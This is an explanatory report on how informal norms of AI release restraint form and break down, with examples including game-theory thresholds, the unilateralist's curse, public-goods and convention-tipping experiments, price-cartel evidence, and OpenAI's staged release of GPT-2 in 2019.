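# How informal industry norms of release restraint form and collapse

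## What release restraint is and when it counts as a norm

The AI company Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms, according to its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Any customer can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas such as hacking. Only organizations that Anthropic has vetted can use Claude Mythos 5.2.

Release restraint means withholding something that could be published or sold, delaying its release, or limiting access to it. AI companies, people who find software flaws and scientists with dangerous results all practise it, often when no law requires it. They have reason to watch what others in their field do, because holding back means giving up money or credit and achieves little if someone else publishes the same thing soon after.

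### Three forms of restraint

In a **staged release**, a developer releases weaker versions first, or widens access step by step, and watches for harm between stages. OpenAI used the term in 2019 when it released its language model GPT-2 in steps, smallest version first. According to *Staged release*, an online forum post, the meaning has since become vaguer. For models that a company keeps on its own servers, the term now means roughly that the company starts with fewer users or functions and fixes what goes wrong before adding more.

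**Coordinated vulnerability disclosure** is release restraint applied to software flaws. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it and publishes the details later, often after a set period such as 90 days. Until a fix exists, publishing the details would help attackers more than users. Many flaws can be withheld at once. When Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April 2026, Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported that the model had found critical flaws in every widely used operating system and web browser, and that 99 percent of the flaws were still unfixed. Anthropic had disclosed only a fraction of them.

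**Publication restraint** means keeping a result or a method out of print. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery from the public.

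AI developers who hold back a model usually withhold a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. A trained model consists of these weights and some code that defines the structure of a neural network. The weights set the strength of the connections between the network's artificial neurons. Training, the expensive part, finds their values. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without going through its developer.

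With **open weights**, the developer publishes the weights file, so users can freely study and alter the model. They can also remove its safety filters, and the developer cannot recall the copies. With **hosted access**, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and users send requests through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software query the model. The developer can watch for misuse, cap requests and close accounts. This limits outside researchers, who can query the model but cannot examine its internals.

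*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks release options on six levels, from most closed to most open: fully closed systems, some of which outsiders do not know exist; staged release; hosted access; API access; downloadable weights; and full release, in which the developer publishes everything, including training data. On this scale, a product can be on general sale and still show restraint, as Fable 5.2 does because its buyers never receive the weights.

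### What makes a practice a norm

Plenty of restraint involves no norm at all. To tell the cases apart one needs a definition, and a precise one comes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Take a rule *R*, a type of situation *S* and a population *P*. *R* is a social norm in *P* if a large enough part of *P* knows that the rule exists and applies to *S*, and prefers to follow it on condition that two expectations hold:

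- **Empirical expectation:** enough other members of *P* follow the rule.
- **Normative expectation:** enough other members think one ought to follow it. For some people this suffices, while others comply only if they also believe that those members may punish a breach.

The preference to follow the rule must be conditional, so that each follower could truthfully say: "if I believed that others did not follow this rule, or did not expect me to, I would not want to follow it either." Any punishment for breaking the rule is informal, ranging from gossip to open censure and ostracism.

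For AI, *R* might be "do not publish the weights of a model that gives serious help to attackers", and *P* might be the few companies able to train such a model. The size of *P* matters because Bicchieri, who lets each follower have a personal threshold for how many others count as "enough", expects that in a small group practically every member must be a conditional follower for the norm to exist. If one of five companies releases such a model, a fifth of the population has broken the rule. The definition also allows a norm to exist while nobody obeys it, if enough people would comply once they saw others doing so.

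Social norms are needed where interests conflict but everyone could gain from cooperating. Bicchieri's example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. If cooperating means holding back and defecting means releasing, Bicchieri's rankings for two kinds of player look like this, with 1 as the best outcome:

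| Outcome | Self-interested lab | Norm-following lab |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2 | 1 |
| It releases, its rival holds back | 1 | 3 |
| Both release | 3 | 2 |
| It holds back, its rival releases | 4 | 4 |

A self-interested lab releases whether or not its rival does. A lab that follows the norm wants to match its rival, so it holds back as long as the rival does and releases once the rival has. For both, the worst outcome is withholding a model when a competitor is already selling one like it. In Bicchieri's terms, the norm turns a game of conflict into one of coordination, and a player who stops expecting others to comply goes back to playing the original game.

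Other kinds of restraint don't depend on other people in this way. The simplest case is a habit. Bicchieri brushes her teeth whether or not anybody else does. A private company policy may look more like a norm, but a firm that would keep to its policy even after every rival had released is following its own rule or morals.

Some restraint also exists merely because it suits each firm. Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014), in *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, call this kind of behavior a rational response. Writing about child marriage, they warn against assuming that a widespread practice must be a norm. If every family in a village separately works out that marrying a daughter early is cheaper, they all behave alike without a norm. The same is true of companies that each keep their model weights secret to protect revenue.

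A lab that releases while its rivals hold back may win customers or fame. This makes restraint different from driving on the right, where nobody gains by being the exception. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* (2022) argues that when rules require sacrifice, believing that others comply is not enough to make people comply, and may even tempt them to free-ride. They must also expect disapproval for breaking the rule, often along with some penalty.

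These distinctions lead to different predictions. Commercial secrecy should last as long as it is profitable. A sincere company policy should survive a rival's release, but a norm might not.

### A test, and why outsiders struggle to apply it

To establish whether a norm is at work, it helps to ask whether anyone held back who would otherwise have released, and whether anyone suffered consequences for releasing.

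"Otherwise" here means if the developer expected its rivals to release and nobody to object. The penalty could be a fine, public criticism, or the loss of staff, customers or invitations. *Diagnosing norms and norm change in rural Bangladesh*, a 2023 study that uses Bicchieri's theory, treats such sanctions as a key indicator that a norm exists. The absence of sanctions is weaker evidence that there is no norm, because a norm that everybody obeys produces no offenders to punish, and Bicchieri allows for norms that nobody enforces.

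In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a critic by listing decisions that had cost the company money. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but did not offer them generally until June, when stronger safeguards against hacking were ready. He wrote that the delay "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

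If so, the company did hold back something it would otherwise have sold. The statement comes from an executive defending the company's record, so it deserves some skepticism. Even at face value, it shows only costly restraint. Scientific American could find no major developer since OpenAI in 2019 that had judged a system too dangerous for the public, so Anthropic had little reason in April to expect others to do the same. On this evidence, the decision was company policy rather than an industry norm. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", which suggests he hopes that one company can raise the industry's standards by showing that responsible development is possible.

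Motives are harder still to establish. Bicchieri points out that when a norm forbids something, observers usually do not see the forbidden behaviour, and they cannot tell from its absence whether a prohibition caused it. They have to find out what people believe and expect. A lab that fears bad press, a lab that guards a trade secret and a lab that worries about harm all look the same to outsiders, because none of them publishes. Solaiman gives competition, intellectual property and misuse as reasons why developers withhold the material needed to rebuild a model, and one company could have all three.

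Observers disagreed about Mythos. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that the announcement was "a PR success, if nothing else", but agreed that defenders should take the model seriously. *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, an article in the technology newsletter Stratechery, expressed sympathy for cynics who read Anthropic's warnings as marketing. The cynics' best evidence is that Anthropic went from regarding no existing safeguards as sufficient to selling a public version in less than three months, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). But the timing would be the same if Anthropic had spent those months building better safeguards, so it doesn't show whether the warnings were marketing.

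A model can also be unavailable for legal reasons. iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally* reported that Anthropic withdrew the models in June 2026 after a US export control order. Mythos was unavailable that month because the company was complying with the order, whatever had kept the model back in April.

Researchers who study norms in villages or laboratories can do better, because they can ask people what they expect and then see whether behaviour follows. Bicchieri and colleagues describe an experiment in which one player divided $10 with another by splitting it evenly, keeping $8, or letting a coin flip decide between those two divisions. If the second player refused the result, neither got anything. Of the dividers, 44 percent chose the even split, 44 percent the coin and 12 percent the $8. The experimenters also paid dividers for correctly guessing which options the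 other side considered fair. Dividers who thought more people would accept the coin as fair were more likely to use it. This was a correlation, and Bicchieri and colleagues add that to prove a norm exists, researchers need to change people's expectations and see whether their choices change.

Researchers cannot experimentally change the expectations of AI companies' boards. The nearest substitute is an event that changes everyone's expectations, especially a rival's release, after which researchers can see who follows and who is criticized. Internal documents and testimony from former staff also help show whether a norm exists, more than public declarations do. Bicchieri suspects that norms about private behaviour outlive others because nobody sees the breaches, and that they can decay very fast once people learn how many breaches there are.

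### The opposing default of openness

Restraint in AI also had to take hold in a field that had its own rules about sharing. The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner, who studied the Human Genome Project, coined the term **knowledge-control regime** for an arrangement that "allocates entitlements and burdens pertaining to knowledge". Such a regime determines who may see, use and pass on what. Examples include patents, military classification and a therapist's duty of confidentiality. These regimes can rest on law or informal practice, and can exist to spread knowledge as well as to confine it.

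*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, applied the idea to machine learning and found two main regimes. Under the first, researchers publish papers at conferences, and anyone may then use the ideas if they cite the paper. The second is an informal expectation that authors will upload their code, and the model itself if training it again would cost too much. Neither regime gave any particular role to risks to society, and attempts to add one had a modest effect. When NeurIPS, the field's most prestigious conference, introduced ethical review in 2020, it flagged 13 papers, rejected four of them on ethical grounds, and accepted nearly 2,000 papers overall.

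Scientists have good reason to want openness, because they can check a claim about a model only if they have the model, and they make progress by building on each other's work. Openness can also improve security. Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) explains that cryptographers share their systems openly so that as many people as possible can look for weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed this view in the same statement in which they withheld their methods, writing that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them."

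Solaiman argues that if a few rich companies hold the models, they also steer the field, and the people most affected by the systems seldom work at those companies. Outside auditors can examine only what the developer lets them see.

In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) traced much of the dispute to differing beliefs about facts. People disagree about whether misuse is a greater danger than concentrated power, how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive, and whether withholding works. Sceptics expect another group to build and release the same thing anyway. Others reply that a delay can still be worth having if defenders use the time, as they do in computer security.

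Machine-learning researchers also enforce openness. They protested when the publisher of *Nature* launched a closed-access journal in their field, and prominent researchers openly criticized OpenAI for withholding GPT-2. A lab that holds back may therefore face a backlash. Yet labs were never as open in practice as in principle. Whittlestone and Ovadya observed that few labs always published fully runnable systems, and that labs often left out data or code for practical and commercial reasons. A lab with such habits could easily use the danger of misuse as an excuse to keep its advances to itself. To prevent this, they proposed an established process for publication decisions, with enough legitimacy that a lab could not simply invoke safety without further explanation.

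## When holding back pays and when it stops paying

In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested lab releases its model no matter what its rival does. But labs face this choice again with every new model, and a lab that releases today may lose what it would have gained from everyone's restraint tomorrow. Economists have worked out when the prospect of such a loss is enough to stop a firm from undercutting its rivals on price. A few firms can keep prices high without ever talking to each other, as long as each expects a price war if it undercuts the rest. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) explains the standard model, which also applies to release restraint if we replace undercutting with releasing.

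### The repeated game

Suppose that in every period each firm chooses whether to hold back or release. Its payoff for that period depends on what everyone does:

- **R** if all hold back. This covers income from whatever restraint still allows, such as hosted access, and the benefit of having no accidents and no angry regulators.
- **T** if it alone releases and picks up the customers and the fame.
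- **P** if all release.

T is the largest and P the smallest. Suppose also that after a single release, everyone releases from the next period on. Firms care less about money that comes later, so a payoff of 1 next period is worth *d* today, where *d* is a number between 0 and 1. At an interest rate of 10 percent per period, *d* is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. It is lower for a firm that might not survive until the next period.

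A firm that holds back forever, along with everyone else, earns

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d).

A firm that releases now earns T once and P ever after:

T + dP + d²P + … = T + dP / (1 − d).

Holding back pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives R ≥ (1 − d)T + dP, and solving for *d* gives

**d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).**

If T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, a firm that releases gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later period. Holding back is worthwhile if *d* is at least 2/4, or 0.5. This threshold is low, since with one-year periods only a firm that discounts the future at more than 100 percent a year would release.

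The relevant period is the time rivals need to respond, because a firm that releases earns T until they do. A firm that puts a weight of 0.7 on payoffs a year away holds back if its rivals can match a release within a year, since 0.7 is above the threshold. If they need two years, the weight falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is below the threshold, and the firm releases. A long technical lead can therefore make defection more attractive by delaying retaliation.

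Ivaldi and colleagues add that a threat deters only if the other firms would want to carry it out. Firms usually do want to match a price cut, since nobody wants to charge a high price while a rival sells for less. But a lab that withholds a model because it thinks the model is dangerous has a reason not to answer a rival's release with its own. A rival who knows this has less to fear from releasing, so the labs most sincere about the danger may be the easiest to exploit.

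The model also can't predict what an industry will do. If *d* is high enough, universal restraint can last, but so can universal release, because no firm gains by being the only one to hold back. Ivaldi and colleagues admit that economic theory offers little guidance on which of the possible outcomes a given industry will settle on.

### Why entrants need more patience

An entrant with the same T and P but an R of only 1.5 has a threshold of (5 − 1.5) / (5 − 1) = 0.875. It gains 3.5 immediately by releasing and loses only 0.5 per period afterwards, so it holds back only if it discounts the future by less than about 14 percent per period. If its R were 1 or lower, restraint would not be worthwhile however patient it was.

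An entrant's R is probably lower, because restraint mostly protects what a firm already has, and an entrant has few customers to keep and little reputation to damage. An incumbent that sells hosted access would compete with its own product if it published the weights, a loss that an entrant with no such product doesn't face. The entrant's *d* may be lower too, because a start-up with money for only one more year places little value on what happens after that.

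Ivaldi and colleagues work out how the threshold changes in a simple market where firms sell the same good at the same cost. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole market's profit for one period, and after that no firm earns a profit.

| Market | Minimum *d* | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *n* equal firms | 1 − 1/n | 0.67 for three firms, 0.8 for five |
| A firm with market share *s* | 1 − s | 0.9 for a share of 10 percent |
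| Two incumbents, with probability *m* of entry in each later period | 1 / (2 − m) | 0.67 if *m* is 0.5 |
| Two firms in a market growing at rate *g* | 1 / (2(1 + g)) | 0.25 if the market doubles every period |

The entry formula describes incumbents even if no entrant ever appears. Incumbents who expect somebody else to spoil the market soon have less to lose by spoiling it themselves. As *m* approaches 1, so does the threshold. An AI company that says "someone else will release this within months" is making the same calculation.

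Market growth alone makes cooperation easier to sustain, because tomorrow's profits are larger than today's. But growing markets also attract entrants, and Ivaldi and colleagues think the overall effect may well be bad for cooperation where entry is easy. They also expect innovation to make cooperation harder, because a firm that may soon leap ahead of its rivals values future cooperation less and has less to fear from their retaliation. The AI industry is growing and innovating quickly, and entry is easy, at least for developers who start from someone else's open weights.

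These exact thresholds do not carry over to AI, where models differ and a release seldom takes every customer.

### The unilateralist's curse

In the repeated game, every firm knows the consequences of a release, and some release anyway because they benefit. Labs also disagree about whether a given release is harmful. A lab may publish a model because it sincerely believes the world will be better off.

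*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers a group whose members all care only about the common good and can each act alone. It shows that if each member acts on their own judgment, the group will act more often than it should.

The simplest case needs one formula. Suppose a release would do more harm than good, and each of *n* parties able to make it has an independent probability *p* of wrongly judging it right. The chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that someone releases is

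**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.**

With *p* = 0.05, each party is right 95 percent of the time, which would be a very good record for judgments of this kind. The chance of at least one mistaken release is still about 23 percent with 5 parties, 64 percent with 20 and 92 percent with 50.

The party that acts is likely to be the one that most underestimates the harm. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) begins with a parallel from auctions, the "winner's curse", where the winner may have paid too much because they valued the item more highly than every other bidder did.

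The formula assumes that the labs' judgments are independent. If all labs relied on the same safety tests and the same experts, they would tend to make the same mistakes. If their judgments were identical, the chance of a release would stay at 5 percent however many labs there were. Real labs share only some of their evidence, so the true figure should lie between 5 percent and the formula's result.

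Nobody in this case is greedy, so the possible remedies are different. Threatening a price war or a counter-release gives a selfish firm a reason to hold back, but it doesn't correct an altruist's mistaken estimate of harm. A penalty severe enough to stop altruists would also stop those who had judged correctly. Better evidence and more discussion might help altruists who misjudge the harm, whereas a firm that releases for profit may already understand it.

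In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle that discourages acting alone. A group could follow it by discussing the decision first, by voting, or by adopting a norm that members defer to the others' view. Suppose five labs agree to release a model only if at least three of them judge it right. If each lab independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it right, the chance of a mistaken release falls from 23 percent, when any lab can release alone, to about 0.1 percent.

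The three-vote rule does harm when release is the right choice but few labs can see it. If each of the five labs has only a 20 percent chance of recognizing this, at least one will do so 67 percent of the time, but the rule lets the release go ahead only 6 percent of the time. When the rule blocks a lab that is correct, that lab is usually alone. A researcher who wants to publish a safety problem that every company prefers to keep quiet could be in the same position.

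How often lone actors turn out to be right has to be judged from history, because the formula assumes that the release is harmful. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply to the paper, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle.

A lab can also correct for the curse without any agreement. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an online post, argues that the curse affects agents who overlook their own fallibility, and that people often mistake it for a flaw in collective action itself. A lab that knows it may be wrong can ask why four capable rivals have not released something similar, and demand stronger evidence before it goes first. This works only if the rivals are holding back because they judge release to be dangerous. If they are guarding trade secrets, their restraint is not evidence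 of danger, and a newcomer can reasonably ignore it.

### What makes cooperation likelier

In the repeated game, a firm is sure that its rivals will hold back until someone defects, but real firms have to guess. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, focuses on this uncertainty. In the paper, a company "cooperates" if it invests enough in making its systems safe, which includes being willing to delay a release until it has established that the system poses no undue risk.

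Let *q* be the probability a lab assigns to its rival holding back, and let S be its payoff if it holds back while the rival releases. Holding back is then the better choice if

**qR + (1 − q)S > qT + (1 − q)P.**

Each of the five factors that Askell and colleagues identify corresponds to one term. The right-hand column applies them to release.

| Factor | Term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *q* is high | Labs can see that rivals have held back similar models |
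| Shared upside | R is high | Customers pay more for models from a careful industry |
| Low exposure | S is not too low | A lab that waited can catch up in weeks |
| Low advantage | T is low | Staff and customers leave a lab that releases first |
| Shared downside | P is low | All labs expect a disaster, or a harsh law, if everyone releases |

With the earlier numbers and S = 0, trust alone does not lead a lab to hold back. Releasing brings 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if it does not, so the lab releases whatever *q* is. Suppose that a lab releasing alone loses staff and customers worth 3, which lowers T to 2. Holding back then becomes the better choice once *q* exceeds 0.5. If the labs also come to fear the consequences of universal release, so that P drops to 0.5, *q* only has to exceed one third. Disapproval can therefore support restraint without making it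 attractive in itself, as long as releasing first becomes less attractive than matching a rival who waits.

Trust and payoffs also affect each other. A lab that shows it trusts its rivals gives them a reason to trust it, and distrust builds in the same way. Since early misreadings can start a collapse, Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness can be useful, but the repeated game with permanent retaliation allows none.

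Their argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which they acknowledge may be false. Firms that come second can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that late movers often do better. If so, T is lower than labs believe, and correcting that belief would itself encourage restraint.

Askell and colleagues also argue that close competitors make cooperation harder, since a lab can lose its place after a small delay. This seems to conflict with the earlier result that a long lead favors defection, but both can be true. A lab just ahead of its rivals fears being overtaken while it waits, while a lab far ahead can release without fearing a quick response. Which effect is larger depends on whether the lab is more worried about losing its lead or more tempted to take advantage of it.

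Finally, repetition encourages restraint only if later rounds matter to the labs. Askell and colleagues argue that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a one-shot game, because one round might decide who leads from then on. In the repeated game, this amounts to a very low *d*. A lab that expects the next model to settle the contest has little reason to keep its rivals' goodwill.

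The two-choice model leaves out some things that matter for actual releases, as its creators say. Cooperation comes in degrees. A company can defect unintentionally by failing to foresee the consequences of thin safety work, and its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has kept its word. Anyone can see when a company publishes weights, but it is much harder to notice that it has loosened the safeguards on a hosted model or widened a list of vetted customers.

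### What people do in experiments

Economists use public-goods games to test whether people cooperate in this way. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), groups of four played ten rounds. In each round, every player got 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project, which paid each of the four players 0.4 tokens for every token in it. A contributor therefore lost 0.6 tokens for every token put in, while the group as a whole gained 0.6.

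If all four contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A lone free rider among full contributors gets 44. These are respectively the R, P and T of the repeated game, and they give a threshold of (44 − 32) / (44 − 20) = 0.5, the same as in the example above. But the players knew when the game would end. Contributing in the last round can't affect later rounds, so purely selfish players would contribute nothing then, and by the same reasoning nothing in any earlier round.

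Players contributed at first, but contributions fell round by round. In another condition, players could see what each of the others had given and pay to reduce another player's earnings. They punished free riders heavily, although it cost them money and brought no material benefit, and they punished more harshly the further someone fell below the group's standard. In groups that kept the same members, average contributions more than doubled, from well under half of the tokens to over four fifths.

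Without punishment, contributions can decline even when few players are selfish. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, trace the decline to people who are willing to match others but want to give slightly less. If everyone gives nine tenths of what the others gave the round before, contributions fall by about 65 percent in ten rounds. AI companies could erode restraint in the same way if each made its safeguards slightly weaker than its competitors' while still believing it followed the norm.

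The experiments had four players, about the number of companies at the top of the AI industry, but the resemblance is otherwise limited. The players had equal stakes and equal power to punish, and they could fine one person, whereas a lab that retaliates by releasing its own model harms every competitor and possibly the public. Experiments with small sums of money also can't show whether a company would give up billions to punish a rival out of indignation. They do lend some support to the norm theory's assumption that people will pay to enforce a standard even when doing so is against their self-interest.

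In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how many defectors it takes to overturn a settled practice. They placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who insisted on a different one.

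Confederates failed in the five groups where they made up less than 25 percent of players. On average, only 6 percent of the other players in those groups were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25 percent or more, most players adopted the new name. Minorities of 25 to 27 percent converted between 72 and 100 percent of the other players. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

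Among five leading AI labs, one release could be enough to end the restraint. Applying the 25 percent figure would wrongly suggest that it takes two, since one lab is 20 percent of the group and two are 40. Centola and colleagues warn that the figure is not universal, and in their model it depends on how many past interactions people remember. More importantly, nobody in the experiment gained by using the unpopular name, whereas a lab that defects does gain. The first defector therefore needs no special commitment, and the second has the added motive of keeping up.

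The asymmetry makes restraint harder to build. A committed minority can win over players who only want to match their partners, but a minority of labs that hold back no matter what cannot win over self-interested rivals in the same way, because their restraint makes releasing alone more profitable. The experiment fits the wider research community better, where thousands of people follow conventions about sharing code and each has less to gain by breaking them.

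### What ended price cartels

Price cartels provide the best available evidence about large firms with real money at stake. Their members are few and often unequal, and each could earn more in the short run by defecting. Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed the empirical research in *What Determines Cartel Success?* and found that cartels last about five years on average across many studies. Many collapse within a year, others last between five and ten years, and a few survive for decades.

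They also examined 19 industries that economic historians had studied closely, with about 50 separate periods of collusion. Entry by outsiders was the main cause of breakdown in just over a third of these periods. Disputes over how to share the gains ended about a quarter. Secret cheating, the danger that theorists write about most, ended fewer than one in ten.

Entry stands out less as a cause of collapse in larger samples. In one set of 71 international cartels, cheating and disagreement together ended 24 percent and entry ended 15 percent. In two older samples, internal conflict was the leading cause. These studies often combine cheating with open disagreement, and Levenstein and Suslow consider case studies better at separating causes. Even so, it is safer to call entry a major cause of collapse than the usual one.

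Their later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities caught after 1990. The cartels had 7.4 members on average and a median life of seven years. Nearly 80 percent ended when antitrust authorities stepped in, although in some cases a member had turned the others in after the arrangement stopped being profitable. Cartels with a member close to bankruptcy were more fragile, as expected if such firms have a low *d*.

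Levenstein and Suslow also found that cartels that actually carried out punishments were more likely to break up. About a third of the cartels instead had a compensation scheme, under which a firm that had sold more than its quota typically bought goods from those that had sold less. These cartels lasted longer. Some of the link between punishment and collapse may arise because troubled cartels punish more. Still, the finding fits poorly with the idea that permanent retaliation holds such arrangements together, though the threat of it may help as long as no firm tests it.

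Incumbents can also accommodate an entrant. The economist Scott Morton, whose work Levenstein and Suslow review, studied 47 attempts to enter markets that merchant shipping cartels controlled. The cartels accommodated some entrants and fought others, typically by halving prices on the entrant's routes for about three months. In the repeated game, accommodating an entrant means raising its R. An entrant with *d* = 0.8, T = 5 and P = 1 holds back if its R is at least 1.8. The entrant in the earlier example has an R of 1.5, so it would need another 0.3 per period to hold back.

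Cartel members met, set quotas and exchanged sales figures, often through a trade association. AI companies that hold back have no such scheme, so their informal norm depends on what each company can observe or guess about the others. That should make restraint more fragile than the cartel figures suggest. But a cartel has to hide from the law and its customers, while companies can openly hold back a dangerous model and may win praise for it. The cartel samples are also skewed, because researchers mostly study cartels that prosecutors caught or that left good records, and cartels that failed quickly often left no trace.

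Norms of release restraint differ from cartels most in how quickly a new entrant can supply the market. In the market for vitamin B6, Chinese producers raised their share from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993, and by the first half of 1994 the cartel's members had recognized that their agreement was no longer viable. The Chinese producers had to make and ship every kilogram they sold, whereas a developer that publishes a model's weights, as happened with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, can supply users worldwide with copies of a single file.

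## GPT-2 in 2019: one lab holds back and others follow

On February 14, 2019, the research lab OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 and declined to publish the largest version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. In one sample that Shevlane reproduces, GPT-2 continued two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes as a news report that included an invented biologist, Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz.

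AI researchers normally published models like GPT-2 in full. OpenAI withheld the full model for nine months, and during that time any group that could build something similar had to decide whether to wait for OpenAI before releasing its own.

### Why OpenAI withheld the model

In 2018 a group of researchers, mostly from Oxford, Cambridge and OpenAI, published a report on the malicious use of AI. They asked whether scientists should sometimes delay or withhold findings for security reasons, and left the question open. In its charter, published soon afterwards, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. According to Shevlane, no other prominent lab was making this argument in public.

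Staff became more worried as they tried out the model. One senior employee, whom Shevlane interviewed and gave a pseudonym, remembered sitting in an airport generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, then posting the first attempts for colleagues. People had already told this employee not to release the model before the US midterm elections of November 2018.

Danger was only part of the motive. The same employee said that OpenAI also wanted to "take a stance and do something different to the default", because labs that didn't start changing their publication norms while it still seemed like a joke would not be ready when it mattered, perhaps five years later. In January 2019, Google researchers published a blog post about a related model design and listed writing long, realistic articles among its exciting applications. OpenAI's staff expected Google to release its work in the usual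 way, so they hurried to speak first, since they could not set an example by withholding something that everyone could already download.

### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes and released them from smallest to largest. This report uses the later parameter counts, which are slightly higher for the three smaller models than those in OpenAI's early posts.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's reasoning |
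|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Others can experiment, but few can quickly build the full model |
| May | 355 million | Many groups can already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | Six months of research with partners, who continue to study the full model |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse, and determined groups can replicate it anyway |

In February, OpenAI also published a technical paper and the code for generating text, but withheld its dataset and training code. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce spam and abuse. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce and publish the model, but believed that withholding it would limit how many could do so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

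At first, OpenAI promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months, without setting a schedule. In May, it introduced the term "staged release" and listed what it had considered before publishing the second model: how easily people could get coherent text out of each size, how much human help this took, signs of misuse, demand for beneficial uses, and how soon others were likely to publish a replication. The last factor matters most for whether a norm survives, because every replication elsewhere weakened OpenAI's reasons for waiting.

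To learn about the larger models without publishing them, OpenAI gave four universities access under a legal agreement that barred commercial use. Cornell studied whether the models' text fooled people, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could detect it. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists could use the models, and the University of Oregon looked at the models' biases.

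Some early results supported caution. OpenAI reported in August that 72 percent of one group of readers had found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would. Detection software was right about 90 to 95 percent of the time, but OpenAI thought a usable system might need to reach 99.9 percent or more. A detector that wrongly flags 5 percent of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million genuine posts, compared with 1,000 at an error rate of 0.1 percent.

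### The groups that waited

Hugging Face, then a start-up building a conversational AI system, trained its own version of GPT-2 soon after the announcement. It was publicly committed to open source, but in May it wrote that it was aligning itself "with OpenAI in not releasing a bigger model until they do." A Hugging Face interviewee told Shevlane that the company held back because it had borrowed so much from GPT-2 that releasing first would have been unfair to OpenAI, and because it expected OpenAI to release the full model soon anyway.

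AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disagreed with OpenAI about the danger. It thought people were exaggerating the fake-news risk relative to the benefits of better writing tools, and it doubted that anyone could suppress the technology. But in August it published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own generator, out of "respect for our colleagues who have thought hard about these issues".

The same month, the chip maker Nvidia described Megatron, a model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. Nvidia published the training code but not the weights. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that Nvidia wanted to avoid bad press after OpenAI's warnings, which is plausible but is a competitor's reading of Nvidia's motives. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard also withheld a 1.4-billion-parameter model that they had trained to study the detection of machine-written text.

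In late May, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model designed to generate fake news, after about two months of work. The user supplied a headline and a web address, and Grover wrote a matching article. Readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team had also trained detectors to recognize Grover's output, and argued that a good generator was the best basis for a good detector.

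Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that *not* releasing such models was the greatest danger, because researchers who could not study them would be unable to respond when attackers built their own. Zellers considered the detectors an adequate defence. Yet the team withheld its largest generator from the public, because some colleagues saw these models as dangerous and a full release might "rub people the wrong way". Zellers followed a rule he disagreed with because others thought he should, which is close to a pure case of Bicchieri's normative expectation.

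The team also complied only loosely. It published its training code, which OpenAI had not done. Zellers emailed the largest model to researchers who asked for it, after searching for their names on Google, so an attacker with a plausible name might have got a copy.

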